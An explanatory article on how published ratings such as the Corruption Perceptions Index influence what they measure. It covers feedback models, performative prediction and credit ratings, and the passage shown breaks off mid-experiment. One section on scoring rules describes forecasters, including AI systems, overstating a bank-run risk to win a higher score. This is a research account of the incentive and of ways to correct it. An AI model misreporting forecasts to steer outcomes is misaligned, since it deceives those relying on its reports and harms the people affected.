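# Endogeneity in expert ratings: when published rankings influence the quantity they measure

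## What it means for a rating to influence what it measures

Governments, investors and the public want to know about things that are hard to observe, such as how much bribery goes on in a country or how carefully a company manages its risks. A common solution is to ask experts for ratings and publish them. But people act on published ratings, and the next ratings partly reflect what those people did. The experts may also remember the old rating when they give the new one. Social scientists treat this as a form of endogeneity, in which a variable that researchers use as an outside cause or measure depends on the thing they use it to explain or measure.

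The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) is a simple example. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, publishes it every year, scoring each country's public sector from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). Suppose a country scores 30, and a manufacturer that was planning a factory there reads the score and builds somewhere else. The government notices, sets up an anti-corruption agency and sends ministers abroad to tell investors about it. Some months later, a risk analyst has to rate the country again. She knows its last score and has read about the new agency, but she can't see whether customs officers still take bribes. Her rating goes into the next index, which the manufacturer also reads.

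People who work on corruption describe each of these steps. Bukovansky (2015), in *Corruption rankings*, discusses the argument that lenders and donors who avoid low-ranking countries deprive them of the money they need for reform. Transparency International Ukraine's *Ukraine gains 1 point in the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index* warns that stalled reforms could lower the country's next score and weaken investor confidence. Zaharudin (2026), in *Malaysia's 2025 CPI Score Increase Signals Positive National Governance Reform*, reports that Malaysia's government wants the country to rank in the top 25 by 2033 and has a task force working on it. These arguments and statements of intent don't establish how large any of the effects are.

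### Conditions, perceptions, evidence and ratings

*Actual conditions*, written q in later formulas, are what a rating should measure, such as how much bribery occurs. *Perceived conditions* are what experts or the public believe about the actual conditions. Raters form their beliefs from evidence such as court cases, newspaper stories, new laws, conversations with businesspeople, and sometimes their own dealings with officials. The *published rating*, written r, is the score, grade or rank that an organisation makes public, and the *rated party* is the government, university or company that receives it.

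Perceived and actual conditions can change separately. Bangladesh gained one point in the 2025 CPI. In Transparency International Bangladesh's *Kleptocracy Fell but Corruption Didn't*, the organisation's director, Iftekharuzzaman, attributes the gain to hopes raised by the July uprising and says the score does not yet reflect what became of the reforms. On his account, perceptions improved more than actual conditions did. Rated parties also distinguish the two. In *Ukraine has improved its score in the Corruption Perceptions Index*, Ukraine's corruption prevention agency (NACP) tells readers that the scores show how experts and executives perceive corruption, not its objective level.

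### Three routes from one rating to the next

A *real response* is a change in actual conditions that a published rating causes. Its strength is written as b in the formulas. A government that dislikes its score might reduce bribery at the port by moving customs payments online, so that officers have fewer chances to ask for bribes. A real response can also make conditions worse. If a low score drives away aid and investment, the state may have less money to pay and supervise its officials, and bribery may rise.

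Economists and sociologists call a rating *self-fulfilling* if publishing it moves conditions towards what it states, as when a low score deprives a country of the money for reform. They call it *self-defeating* if publishing it moves conditions away from what it states, as when a low score shames a government into reform. Campaigners who publish low scores hope for this second effect. High scores can also be self-defeating, with worse results. Bukovansky raises the possibility that a good ranking protects "virtuous" countries from closer scrutiny. If corruption then grew, conditions would move away from the high score, while the lack of scrutiny would help to keep the score high.

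A *presentational response* is a change in the evidence raters see without a matching change in actual conditions. Its size is g in the formulas. For example, a government might pass a law requiring officials to declare their assets but never check the declarations. Bukovansky uses "mock compliance" for anti-corruption efforts that serve to impress investors and donors. Such efforts can affect the answers to the questions behind the CPI. According to the source description for Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025*, the questions for experts from Freedom House, a democracy watchdog, include whether a country has adequate laws on financial disclosure. A new law is a legitimate reason to answer that question more favourably, but if "actual conditions" means the amount of bribery, they have not changed.

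*Carry-over* is the direct effect of earlier published ratings on experts' later judgements, with weight w in the formulas. The analyst in London, unsure whether the country deserves 30 or 35, may settle close to 30 because that was the last score. Rating procedures can encourage this. Freedom House requires substantial evidence for a proposed change of score, and Transparency International mentions no matching requirement for an unchanged score. Requiring evidence is sensible because it stops scores from changing on the basis of rumours, but it also favours last year's score when the evidence is thin.

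Someone who sees only the published rating can't tell these routes apart. Malaysia's score rose from 50 to 52 in the 2025 index. Two surveys of business executives showed large gains, one from 38 to 50 and the other from 50 to 64. Zaharudin, a senior director at the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission and so an interested party, reads the gains as growing confidence among investors in the country's institutions. The two gains total 26 points, which alone would raise the average of the nine sources by 2.9. The published score rose by only 2, so the other seven sources must have stayed roughly flat or fallen on balance, and at least six of those seven are expert assessments. Executives therefore saw an improvement that the experts, taken together, did not. Bribery may have fallen in the places where executives deal with the state. The government may also have presented its reforms well. Its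 task force has six focus groups that examine what influences perceptions of the country's integrity, including procurement, enforcement and investment risk.

### How feedback differs from other problems with ratings

Endogeneity is a familiar weakness of corruption research. *Measurement and Research Methods Biases in Corruption Research*, by Delios, Malesky and colleagues, reviews work on corruption in 24 leading journals of business, economics and political science, and lists the failure to deal with endogeneity among six recurring faults. An economist might, for example, compare CPI scores with foreign investment to learn whether corruption deters investors. If investors read the CPI, a bad score may reduce investment even where bribery has not changed. If the loss of investment then affects bribery, or what experts think of the country, the score also depends on investment. The economist's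 estimate mixes these effects with any effect of corruption itself on investment.

One can test whether a problem is feedback by imagining that the experts fill in their questionnaires as usual but nobody ever sees the results. Feedback from the ratings would disappear, but several other problems would remain.

Random measurement error would remain. One analyst happens to read a harsh article and scores a country too low, while another scores it too high. Errors of this kind shrink when one averages many ratings: if each of eight ratings has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has an error of about 3.5 points. *Correlated errors*, which are mistakes that several raters share, do not shrink in this way. For n ratings whose errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average is

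σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ].

If the errors in eight ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is 7.5 points, and even an unlimited number of raters would reduce it only to about 7.1. Feedback can produce correlated errors, because all the raters may have read the same published score, but a misleading news story that they all believed can also produce them.

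The *halo effect* is the influence of a general impression, such as one of wealth or success, on the judgement of a specific quality. An expert may assume that a rich and orderly country has little corruption without knowing much about its procurement offices. This can happen without any earlier rating, although a famous ranking can become part of the general impression.

Ordinary reverse causality can occur even if the ratings are never published. Suppose that economic growth allows a state to pay its officials better and that they take fewer bribes as a result. A researcher who finds that less corrupt countries grow faster may then conclude that low corruption causes growth, when at least some of the causation runs from growth to corruption. In this example, actual corruption responds to growth rather than to the ratings.

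Real ratings rarely go unpublished, so researchers look for the nearest substitute for an unpublished rating. A *natural experiment* is an event outside the parties' control that changes a rating or its visibility while actual conditions stay the same. If investment falls after such an event, a change in bribery can't be the reason. Researchers can also bypass the raters with an *experience survey*, which asks respondents what happened to them, such as whether they paid a bribe, rather than what they believe.

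### How Transparency International builds the index

Transparency International bases its Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) on perceptions because people hide corruption. *The ABCs of the CPI* explains that corrupt acts usually come to light only through scandals or prosecutions. Counting those would be misleading, since many corruption trials may reflect either widespread corruption or unusually good prosecutors. The index therefore relies on the judgment of people who ought to know. It leaves out citizens' own experience of corruption, as well as money laundering, tax fraud and corruption within the private sector.

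Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), the 31st and latest edition, came out on 10 February 2026 and covers 182 countries and territories. Transparency International does no rating of its own but combines 13 sources from 12 institutions, and the raters differ a good deal between sources. Staff analysts score countries for three commercial risk firms (the Economist Intelligence Unit, S&P Global and the PRS Group), and staff economists do so for the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Freedom House, the World Justice Project, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) and two indices of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, rely on country experts, many of them academics. The other three sources are surveys of business executives.

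The questions differ too. The World Economic Forum asks executives how common bribes are in connection with imports, utilities, taxes, public contracts and court decisions. The business school IMD asks only whether bribery and corruption "exist or do not exist", on a scale from 1 to 6. For its Transformation Index, Bertelsmann asks how far the state prosecutes officials who abuse their positions and how well the government contains corruption.

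To put such different answers on one scale, Transparency International first reverses the sources in which a high number means more corruption. It then takes the mean and standard deviation of each source in a baseline year and applies the formula

rescaled score = (original score − baseline mean) ÷ baseline standard deviation × 20 + 45.

The 45 and the 20 are the index's mean and standard deviation in 2012. If a source with a scale from 1 to 10 had a baseline mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a country with an original score of 4 would be half a standard deviation below the mean, so its rescaled score would be 45 − 10 = 35. Rescaled scores below 0 become 0, and those above 100 become 100.

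Not every source covers every country, which would distort the baseline if the gaps were left unfilled. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025), written for the previous edition, describes how statisticians fill them with regression estimates from the sources with wide coverage. They use these estimates only to calculate the baseline mean and standard deviation, never a country's score. Because the scale is anchored to 2012, the world average can change over time. It is now 42, the worst level in more than a decade, according to Good Authority's *Why measuring corruption is important* (2026). Scores from a single source are harder to follow over many years. Transparency International's *Technical Note on the Methodology* (2025) reports that the index changed how it uses the World Economic Forum's survey, so the rescaling had to be recalculated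 and the new source scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

A country's CPI score is the simple average of its rescaled scores, rounded to a whole number. A country needs at least three sources to appear.

### Ukraine's score in the 2025 index

Ukraine scored 36 in the 2025 index, one point more than the year before. Eight sources cover the country. The table combines Transparency International's description of the sources with the changes that Transparency International Ukraine reports.

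| Source | Who answers | Period covered, or date of the answers | Change in rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, Nations in Transit | Report authors, with outside reviewers | January–December 2023 | 0 |
| S&P Global Insights | Staff analysts | October–December 2023 | 0 |
| Bertelsmann Transformation Index | Two country experts, with reviewers | January 2023–January 2025 | +5 |
| V-Dem | Typically five country experts | January–December 2024 | 0 |
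| PRS Group | Staff analysts | September 2024–August 2025 | 0 |
| World Justice Project | Local practitioners and academics | February–June 2025 | 0 |
| World Economic Forum | Business executives | March–August 2025 | −2 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | Staff analysts | Ratings available in September 2025 | 0 |

The changes add up to 3 points, and dividing by eight gives a rise of about 0.4 in the average. The published score rose by a whole point because of rounding. For example, an average of 35.2 would become 35.6, and the score would go from 35 to 36.

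Bertelsmann's index, the only source that rose, averages two questions, each scored from 1 to 10. With the illustrative standard deviation of 2 used above, a one-point rise on one question would lift the average by half a point and the rescaled score by 5. One changed answer could therefore account for the whole gain. Andrii Borovyk, the director of Transparency International Ukraine, attributes the extra point to the work of Ukraine's anti-corruption court, investigators and prosecutors. He may be right about their work, but the index is weak evidence for it.

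The table also shows that scores can persist without any expert remembering earlier ones. Freedom House discontinued its report in 2025. Its score and the S&P score reuse the previous edition's data and could not have changed, so a quarter of Ukraine's 2025 score describes the country as it was in 2023. A scandal that broke in the autumn of 2025 came too late for any of the eight sources. A researcher who finds that CPI scores change slowly has to account for reused data before attributing this to carry-over.

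Transparency International publishes a standard error with each score:

standard error = (σ ÷ √n) × √[(N − n) ÷ (N − 1)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the country's rescaled scores, n is the number of sources that cover the country and N is the total number of sources, 13. If Ukraine's eight scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (again an illustrative figure), the standard error would be 2.3. The 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, from about 32 to 40. A separate test compares one year with another. Under the same assumption, Ukraine's score would have to move by almost 9 points for the change to be significant.

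The interval measures how much the sources disagree with each other, not how far they are from the truth. The European Commission's research centre audited the index in 2017. Valerio reports in *What does the Corruption Perceptions Index tell us* that the centre concluded the index may be more reliable than any single source. That conclusion is fair if the sources make independent errors. If analysts at all eight institutions lean towards last year's score, their ratings will tend to agree more closely and the interval will narrow, even though nobody has learned anything new about bribery. Later sections cover statistical tests for such shared errors and comparisons of perceptions with audits and experience surveys.

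### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The other dominant measure in research on corruption comes from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which include control of corruption as one of six indicators. The WGI draw on a wider range of sources than the CPI, including household surveys. The CPI gives equal weight to every source that covers a country, while the WGI use a statistical model that assumes each source's score reflects the country's true level of governance plus some error. The model treats sources whose scores agree closely with the others as more precise and gives them more weight.

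This improves the estimate when the sources err independently. When several of them share an error, perhaps because their analysts have all read the same published ratings, the model treats their agreement as a sign of precision and gives them more weight. The CPI and the WGI also share some data. S&P stopped supplying its scores directly to Transparency International in 2015, and the CPI now takes them from the World Bank's WGI website, so agreement between the two measures about a country is partly a result of this overlap.

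## Theoretical models of ratings that change their subject

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes how a rumour of insolvency ruins the Last National Bank. The bank is solvent in 1932 but, like any bank, can't repay all its depositors on the same day. When enough of them believe the rumour, they queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank becomes insolvent within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He writes that such prophecies bring about a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right from the start.

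Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his day excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. Many Black workers, short of work and shut out of the unions, then took jobs at firms whose employees were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their belief. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, which had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. The comparison is imperfect, because those industries may have differed in other ways, but it is the right kind of test because it checks whether a group's behaviour changes when its treatment does.

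Other scholars later rediscovered the idea. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists several of their names for it, including the "Oedipus effect" and a form of "performativity", a term computer scientists have since adopted. Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false, which is too narrow for ratings because a score that is accurate when published may still help keep a country where it is. A more useful question for ratings is whether a published score can still be accurate after people have reacted to it.

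### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. For example, if a ministry forecasts a high price for wheat, farmers plant more and the price falls.

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that a public prediction of prices can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar proof the same year about elections, in which some voters flock to the likely winner and others rally to the underdog. Both proofs concern public predictions because a prediction kept private doesn't affect the outcome.

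Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if P = R(P), in which case mathematicians call P a fixed point of R. Suppose the outcome is a score between 0 and 100. Then R(P) − P is at least zero when P = 0, because the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at most zero when P = 100, because the outcome can't be higher. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the difference must equal zero for some P from 0 to 100, and that forecast comes true.

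For example, let R(P) = 80 − 0.6P be the outcome after forecast P is published, so that a favorable forecast makes a government complacent and an unfavorable one shames it into reform. A forecast of 80 leads to an outcome of 32, and a forecast of 20 leads to 68. A forecast of 50 is correct because it leads to an outcome of 50. Grunberg (1986) argues in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating predictions have at least one version that remains correct after publication.

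The proof requires the outcome to stay within fixed limits. If traders always bid a price to 5 above the forecast, then R(P) = P + 5 and no forecast is right. A score from 0 to 100 meets this requirement.

Continuity is harder to guarantee. Suppose that governments with a score below 50 reform until conditions reach 60, while governments with 50 or more relax until conditions fall to 40. Every forecast below 50 is then too low, and every forecast of 50 or above is too high. Barrow (*In short*, 1998) objected to Simon's proof on the related ground that people make discrete choices, to which the theorem doesn't apply. His objection is strongest where one large lender or donor makes the decision. Where thousands of investors each have a different threshold, their combined response moves in small steps, and a forecast can be accurate to within about one step.

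A forecaster also has to know R to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief gives a different R and a different fixed point. He describes 1964 work by the economist Rothschild on a farm commodity whose price swings from season to season. With perfect public forecasts the swings shrink and the price settles, but with imperfect ones it never reaches equilibrium. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

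Palacio-Vera's own model requires less knowledge because it lets people revise their expectations after each mistake. He divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (such as drivers avoiding a crowded road), and "trackers", who do the same (such as depositors in a bank run). If a significant share of people are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private prediction is possible. Investors who want to invest where others do resemble trackers, so an agency that rates countries for them could be right mainly because they trust it.

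### A linear model of ratings

A simple model shows how hard it is to recognise such an effect in practice. Take a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. Actual conditions in year t depend on the rating published the year before:

q(t) = q0 + b·r(t−1).

Here q0 stands for conditions without any published rating. The real response, b, is positive if a better rating improves conditions and negative if it worsens them. The experts see actual conditions correctly but give some weight, w, to their previous rating:

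r(t) = (1−w)·q(t) + w·r(t−1).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

r(t) = (1−w)·q0 + [w + (1−w)·b]·r(t−1).

With the values in the table, three different cases produce the same equation for the rating, r(t) = 25 + 0.6·r(t−1). In the first, experts rely heavily on old ratings and nobody else reacts to them. In the second, ratings strongly affect conditions, and experts judge afresh every year. The third combines the two.

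| | Carry-over only | Mixed | Real response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over, w | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real response, b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Conditions without ratings, q0 | 62.5 | 50 | 25 |
| Conditions one year after a rating of 40 | 62.5 | 58 | 49 |
| New rating in that year | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Rating in the long run | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Conditions in the long run | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Conditions after publication ends | 62.5 | 50 | 25 |

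After a rating of 40, the next ratings are 49, 54.4 and 57.6 in every world, and they settle at 62.5. Even with a century of these ratings, a researcher could not tell which world produced them, because the model has three unknowns and the researcher could estimate only two numbers from the series, 25 and 0.6. But the effect of the ratings on conditions differs greatly between the worlds. If the organisation stopped publishing, conditions would stay at 62.5 in the carry-over world, fall to 50 in the mixed world and fall to 25 in the world with only the real response.

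Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Setting w = 0.6875, b = −0.28 and q0 = 80 gives the same equation for the rating, r(t) = 25 + 0.6·r(t−1). With these values, publication worsens conditions, and ending it would raise them from 62.5 to 80.

The figures for ending publication depend on an unstated assumption that having no rating has the same effect as having a rating of zero. Investors might instead treat an unrated country like one with a score of 40, in which case conditions after publication ended would be 62.5, 58 and 49 in the table's three worlds. The ratings before that point would be the same under both assumptions, so they don't help in choosing between them either.

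In the model, a rating can be accurate and still have caused part of what it reports. Auditors who measured bribery perfectly after everything had settled would find conditions of 62.5 in all three worlds, matching the rating. In the world with only a real response, 37.5 of those points exist because of the rating. An audit while the rating is still moving would tell the worlds apart. In the year after a rating of 40, it would find 62.5, 58 or 49, depending on the world. A natural experiment that shifts only the rating would also separate them. Later sections cover attempts to measure investors' reactions and to estimate w and b.

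### Presentation and effort

So far the experts have seen actual conditions correctly. A presentational response of size g adds to the evidence they see, so the rating becomes

r(t) = (1−w)·[q(t) + g] + w·r(t−1).

If the government in the mixed world, with w = 0.5, b = 0.2 and q0 = 50, improves its appearance by g = 8, the rating follows r(t) = 29 + 0.6·r(t−1) and settles at 72.5. Actual conditions settle at 64.5. The lasting gap of 8 points equals g. Carry-over affects how fast the rating settles, but not the level it settles at.

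Actual conditions have also risen by 2 points, because the better appearance raised the rating and the higher rating attracted investment that improved conditions. A negative b would reverse this effect. If q0 were 75 and b were −0.2, conditions without any presentation would again settle at 62.5, but a presentational response of 8 would lower them to about 61.2, because a better rating would relieve the pressure to reform.

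This calculation leaves out the time that presentation takes from other work. Officials who prepare reports for raters could have been inspecting customs offices. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 article on employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If work on one task leaves less time and energy for another, higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less teaching of whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure.

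The linear model can include this trade-off. If each point of presentation takes away half a point of real improvement, a g of 8 lowers q0 from 50 to 46. The rating then settles at 67.5 and conditions at 59.5. The rating is 5 points higher and conditions are 3 points worse than they would be if the government made no effort at presentation. In this version, presentation harms conditions whenever each point of it takes away more than b points of real improvement.

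Whether a strong incentive to improve the rating helps or does harm depends on how far the reforms that impress raters also reduce bribery. Moving customs payments online can do both. If most reforms that impress raters are like this, the incentive helps. It does harm when a government can easily satisfy the raters with reforms that have little effect on bribery, such as asset declarations that nobody checks.

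Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control, a principle now known as Goodhart's law. Similarly, in the model, the evidence matches conditions until the government starts to care about the rating, and then exceeds them by g. A researcher who compared ratings with audits in the early years of an index, before much depended on it, might find close agreement that didn't last.

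Computer scientists study the same behaviour under the name *strategic classification*, in which people change the information a model receives to get a better result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that offers extra care to patients a model classes as likely to return. A patient who knows this might exaggerate her symptoms before she leaves.

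### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these questions into machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model, the new data partly reflect the old model. Experts are in a similar position when they revise their ratings every year in response to conditions that earlier ratings helped create.

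The theory defines two standards for a model. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that arise after people react to it, so retraining on those data would not change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, once people had reacted to it, would have a smaller error. A bank can check stability with data it already has, but to check optimality it would have to know what would have happened under models it never used.

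An example from Perdomo and colleagues, put here in terms of loans, shows how stable and optimal forecasts differ. Half of the borrowers are strong and half are weak, and without any forecasts 70 per cent of the strong and 30 per cent of the weak would repay. Forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. When the bank moves a forecast 10 points away from 50 per cent, the true repayment rate moves 2 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 75 and 25 per cent, which exactly match the resulting repayment rates. The optimal forecasts are about 83 and 17 per cent, although about 77 per cent of the strong and 23 per cent of the weak borrowers then repay. The optimal forecasts still have a slightly smaller average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because the bank's exaggeration makes borrowers' behaviour more extreme and so easier to predict. It also makes weak borrowers default more often.

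Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error *steering*, in contrast to *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is. In the linear model above, steering does not reduce error, because a rating changes the level of conditions but not their predictability.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining settles at a stable point. The condition is

ε < γ/β.

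The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error: γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards away from the best model, and β how strongly its slope changes with the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If any assumption fails, retraining may never converge. If the assumptions hold and the loss does not change too steeply with the data, every stable model also lies close to the optimal ones.

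For the linear model without carry-over and with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. If b were −1.2, a rating 5 points too high would lead to one 6 points too low, then one 7.2 points too high, and so on until the ratings reached the ends of the scale. With a carry-over of 0.5, the same 5-point error would lead to a rating only half a point too low. Experts who rely partly on their old ratings can therefore stabilise a system in which governments overreact, even though their ratings are less accurate in any given year.

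Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which ε lies between half of the limit γ/β and the limit itself. Retraining then converges to the model with the largest error, measured after people have reacted. The bank could not detect this from its current data, because no other model fits that data better.

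Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question and dropped the assumption of continuity. He proved that a forecaster can always make predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react, provided that outcomes are bounded and the forecaster can randomize between forecasts. The method makes forecasts over many rounds, correcting for past errors, then picks at random one of the forecasting rules it used. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

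In the same paper he shows why such forecasts may be undesirable. Suppose an event becomes 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and 1 point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more is right on average, but the event then has about a 50 per cent chance of happening, and the average squared error is about 0.25. If she always announced 0 per cent, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time and the error would be only 0.01. The error would be the same if she always announced 100 per cent, but the event would happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event is a default, the choice between these two forecasts matters a great deal to the borrower, even though they are equally accurate.

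The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, but a country that has lost its investors may not win them back as soon as its score improves. Perdomo's method also requires observing the outcome in every round, as a bank does when it learns which borrowers default. Corruption experts never learn how much bribery there was, so his guarantee doesn't extend to them.

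### Credit ratings with more than one accurate value

The linear model has only one resting point, because a straight line with a slope other than 1 crosses the line r = q once. Nonlinear responses can have several, a possibility economists have studied most closely for credit ratings. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2006), by Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits, models a firm that borrows and then chooses between a safer and a riskier project.

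In a simplified version with invented figures, the firm borrows 100. The safer project pays 190 with a probability of 80 per cent, and the riskier one pays 220 with a probability of 50 per cent. Either project pays nothing if it fails. Lenders who expect the safer project need a promised repayment of 125 to break even, since 80 per cent of 125 is 100. With that repayment, the owners can expect a profit of 52 from the safer project and 47.5 from the riskier one, so they choose the safer. Lenders who expect the riskier project need a promised repayment of 200. The safer project can't pay that much even when it succeeds, while the riskier one leaves the owners an expected profit of 10, so they choose the riskier.

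An agency that announces a 20 per cent risk of default will be right if lenders believe it, and so will an agency that announces 50 per cent. The first outcome is better, because the safer project produces 152 on average and the riskier one 110. Boot and his co-authors argue that ratings are useful in such cases because they coordinate lenders' expectations. This works if enough large investors tie their decisions to the rating, as pension funds do when their rules forbid them to hold low-rated bonds. The agency can also give a firm a reason to reduce its risks by warning that it is considering a downgrade.

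Gustavo Manso's 2013 article *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* examines firms whose interest payments rise when an agency downgrades them. Higher payments lead the owners to default sooner, which justifies the lower rating. Manso finds that even an agency that aims only at accuracy may respond to a small shock by cutting a rating several grades at once, or may set off an immediate default. Competition between agencies can lead to more downgrades and defaults. He concludes that agencies should consider both the accuracy of their ratings and the effect on a borrower's survival.

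One objection is that an agency that starts to weigh consequences may end up flattering its clients, and lenders would then stop believing it. Fybish and Susnjak describe two general positions that Khosrowi contrasts. The first is that a forecaster may welcome the effects of her predictions and use them, and the second is that she should model those effects and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, since the first can undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The conflict is mild in the example of the two projects. An agency that chooses 20 per cent over 50 misleads nobody, because either figure is accurate once lenders act on it. But the agency needs to know that both figures are possible, and its 20 per cent will be wrong if too few lenders follow it.

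### Rewarding experts for accurate forecasts

Statisticians use *proper scoring rules* to reward forecasters for accuracy and keep them honest. Such a rule gives an expert points based on her forecast and the outcome, so that she expects the most points when she reports what she believes. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who gives an event a probability of p receives 2p − p² − (1−p)² if it happens and 2(1−p) − p² − (1−p)² if it doesn't. If the true probability is 30 per cent regardless of what she announces, her best forecast is 30 per cent.

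Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when the announcement changes the probability. They had in mind both human experts and AI systems that only make forecasts. In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and its readers' reactions make the true probability

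f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)·(p − 0.6)·(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts (10, 60 and 90 per cent) are exactly right after publication. With this function, the quadratic rule gives an honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent an expected score of 0.82. The forecaster can do better by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to 94.6 per cent and her expected score to 0.892. She overstates the risk by more than 5 percentage points and makes a run almost certain, whereas the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10 per cent.

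She has this incentive because a scoring rule gives more points for a closer match between forecast and outcome, but also for an outcome that is easier to predict. Since her forecast influences the outcome, she can score higher by accepting a slightly worse match in exchange for a more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast earns the best expected score when forecasts have no influence) has this weakness in some situations, even where only one forecast would be exactly right. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

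They also derive a limit on the error. The limit rises with the forecast's influence and with the extra points available for certainty, and falls as the rule penalises misreporting more heavily. For events with two possible outcomes and a forecast of limited influence, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error arbitrarily small, but this is impossible for three or more outcomes. A designer could therefore largely correct the incentive for a forecast of default or no default, but not for one that assigns probabilities to several possible levels of corruption.

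Another approach removes the forecaster's reason to consider her influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets, and forecasters who adjust to the last observed probability, end up at or near forecasts that come true. The forecast they reach can depend on where they start. In the bank example, a forecaster who begins at 50 per cent moves to 47.6 and eventually to 10, while one who begins at 70 moves to 71.8 and eventually to 90.

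## Randomised experiments on beliefs, ratings and behaviour

In the linear model above, experts who repeat their earlier ratings and governments that react to their scores can produce the same series of ratings. A researcher could separate the two effects by adding 10 points to the published scores of a randomly chosen half of the world's countries. Actual conditions in the two halves would initially be the same on average, so any later difference beyond what chance produces would have to come from the added points. In the mixed case of the model, with w = 0.5 and b = 0.2, conditions in the half with raised scores would be 2 points better after a year, and its next rating would be 6 points higher. Of those 6 points, 5 would be carry-over from the raised scores and 1 would reflect the improvement in conditions.

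Researchers cannot publish false expert ratings on a large scale, so they have used substitutes such as flyers, votes on comments and charts of unknown songs to test individual steps by which ratings might influence what they measure. Random assignment makes the effect at each step fairly clear, but it is harder to know how far the results apply to expert ratings.

### Whether people who expect corruption pay more bribes

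A low corruption score can be self-fulfilling if citizens who think corruption is common become more willing to take part in it. In *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues (2016) argue that people's willingness to bribe depends on whether they expect the other side to take part. A driver who offers a bribe to an honest police officer risks a second penalty, so offering one makes sense only if the driver expects most officers to accept. An officer who asks for a bribe runs a similar risk. The paper's model has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone is willing to bribe and one in which nobody is, and a country with good laws can still end up in the first if its people are cynical enough.

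Between October 2013 and April 2014, interviewers visited 4,200 adults in and around San José, the capital of Costa Rica. About a third of them, chosen at random, saw a flyer showing that the share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed corruption rose from 16 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2011. Another third saw a flyer about how few assault cases end in prison, to check whether any bad news about the state would have the same effect. The rest saw no flyer. Later in the interview, the interviewers asked everyone whether they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket.

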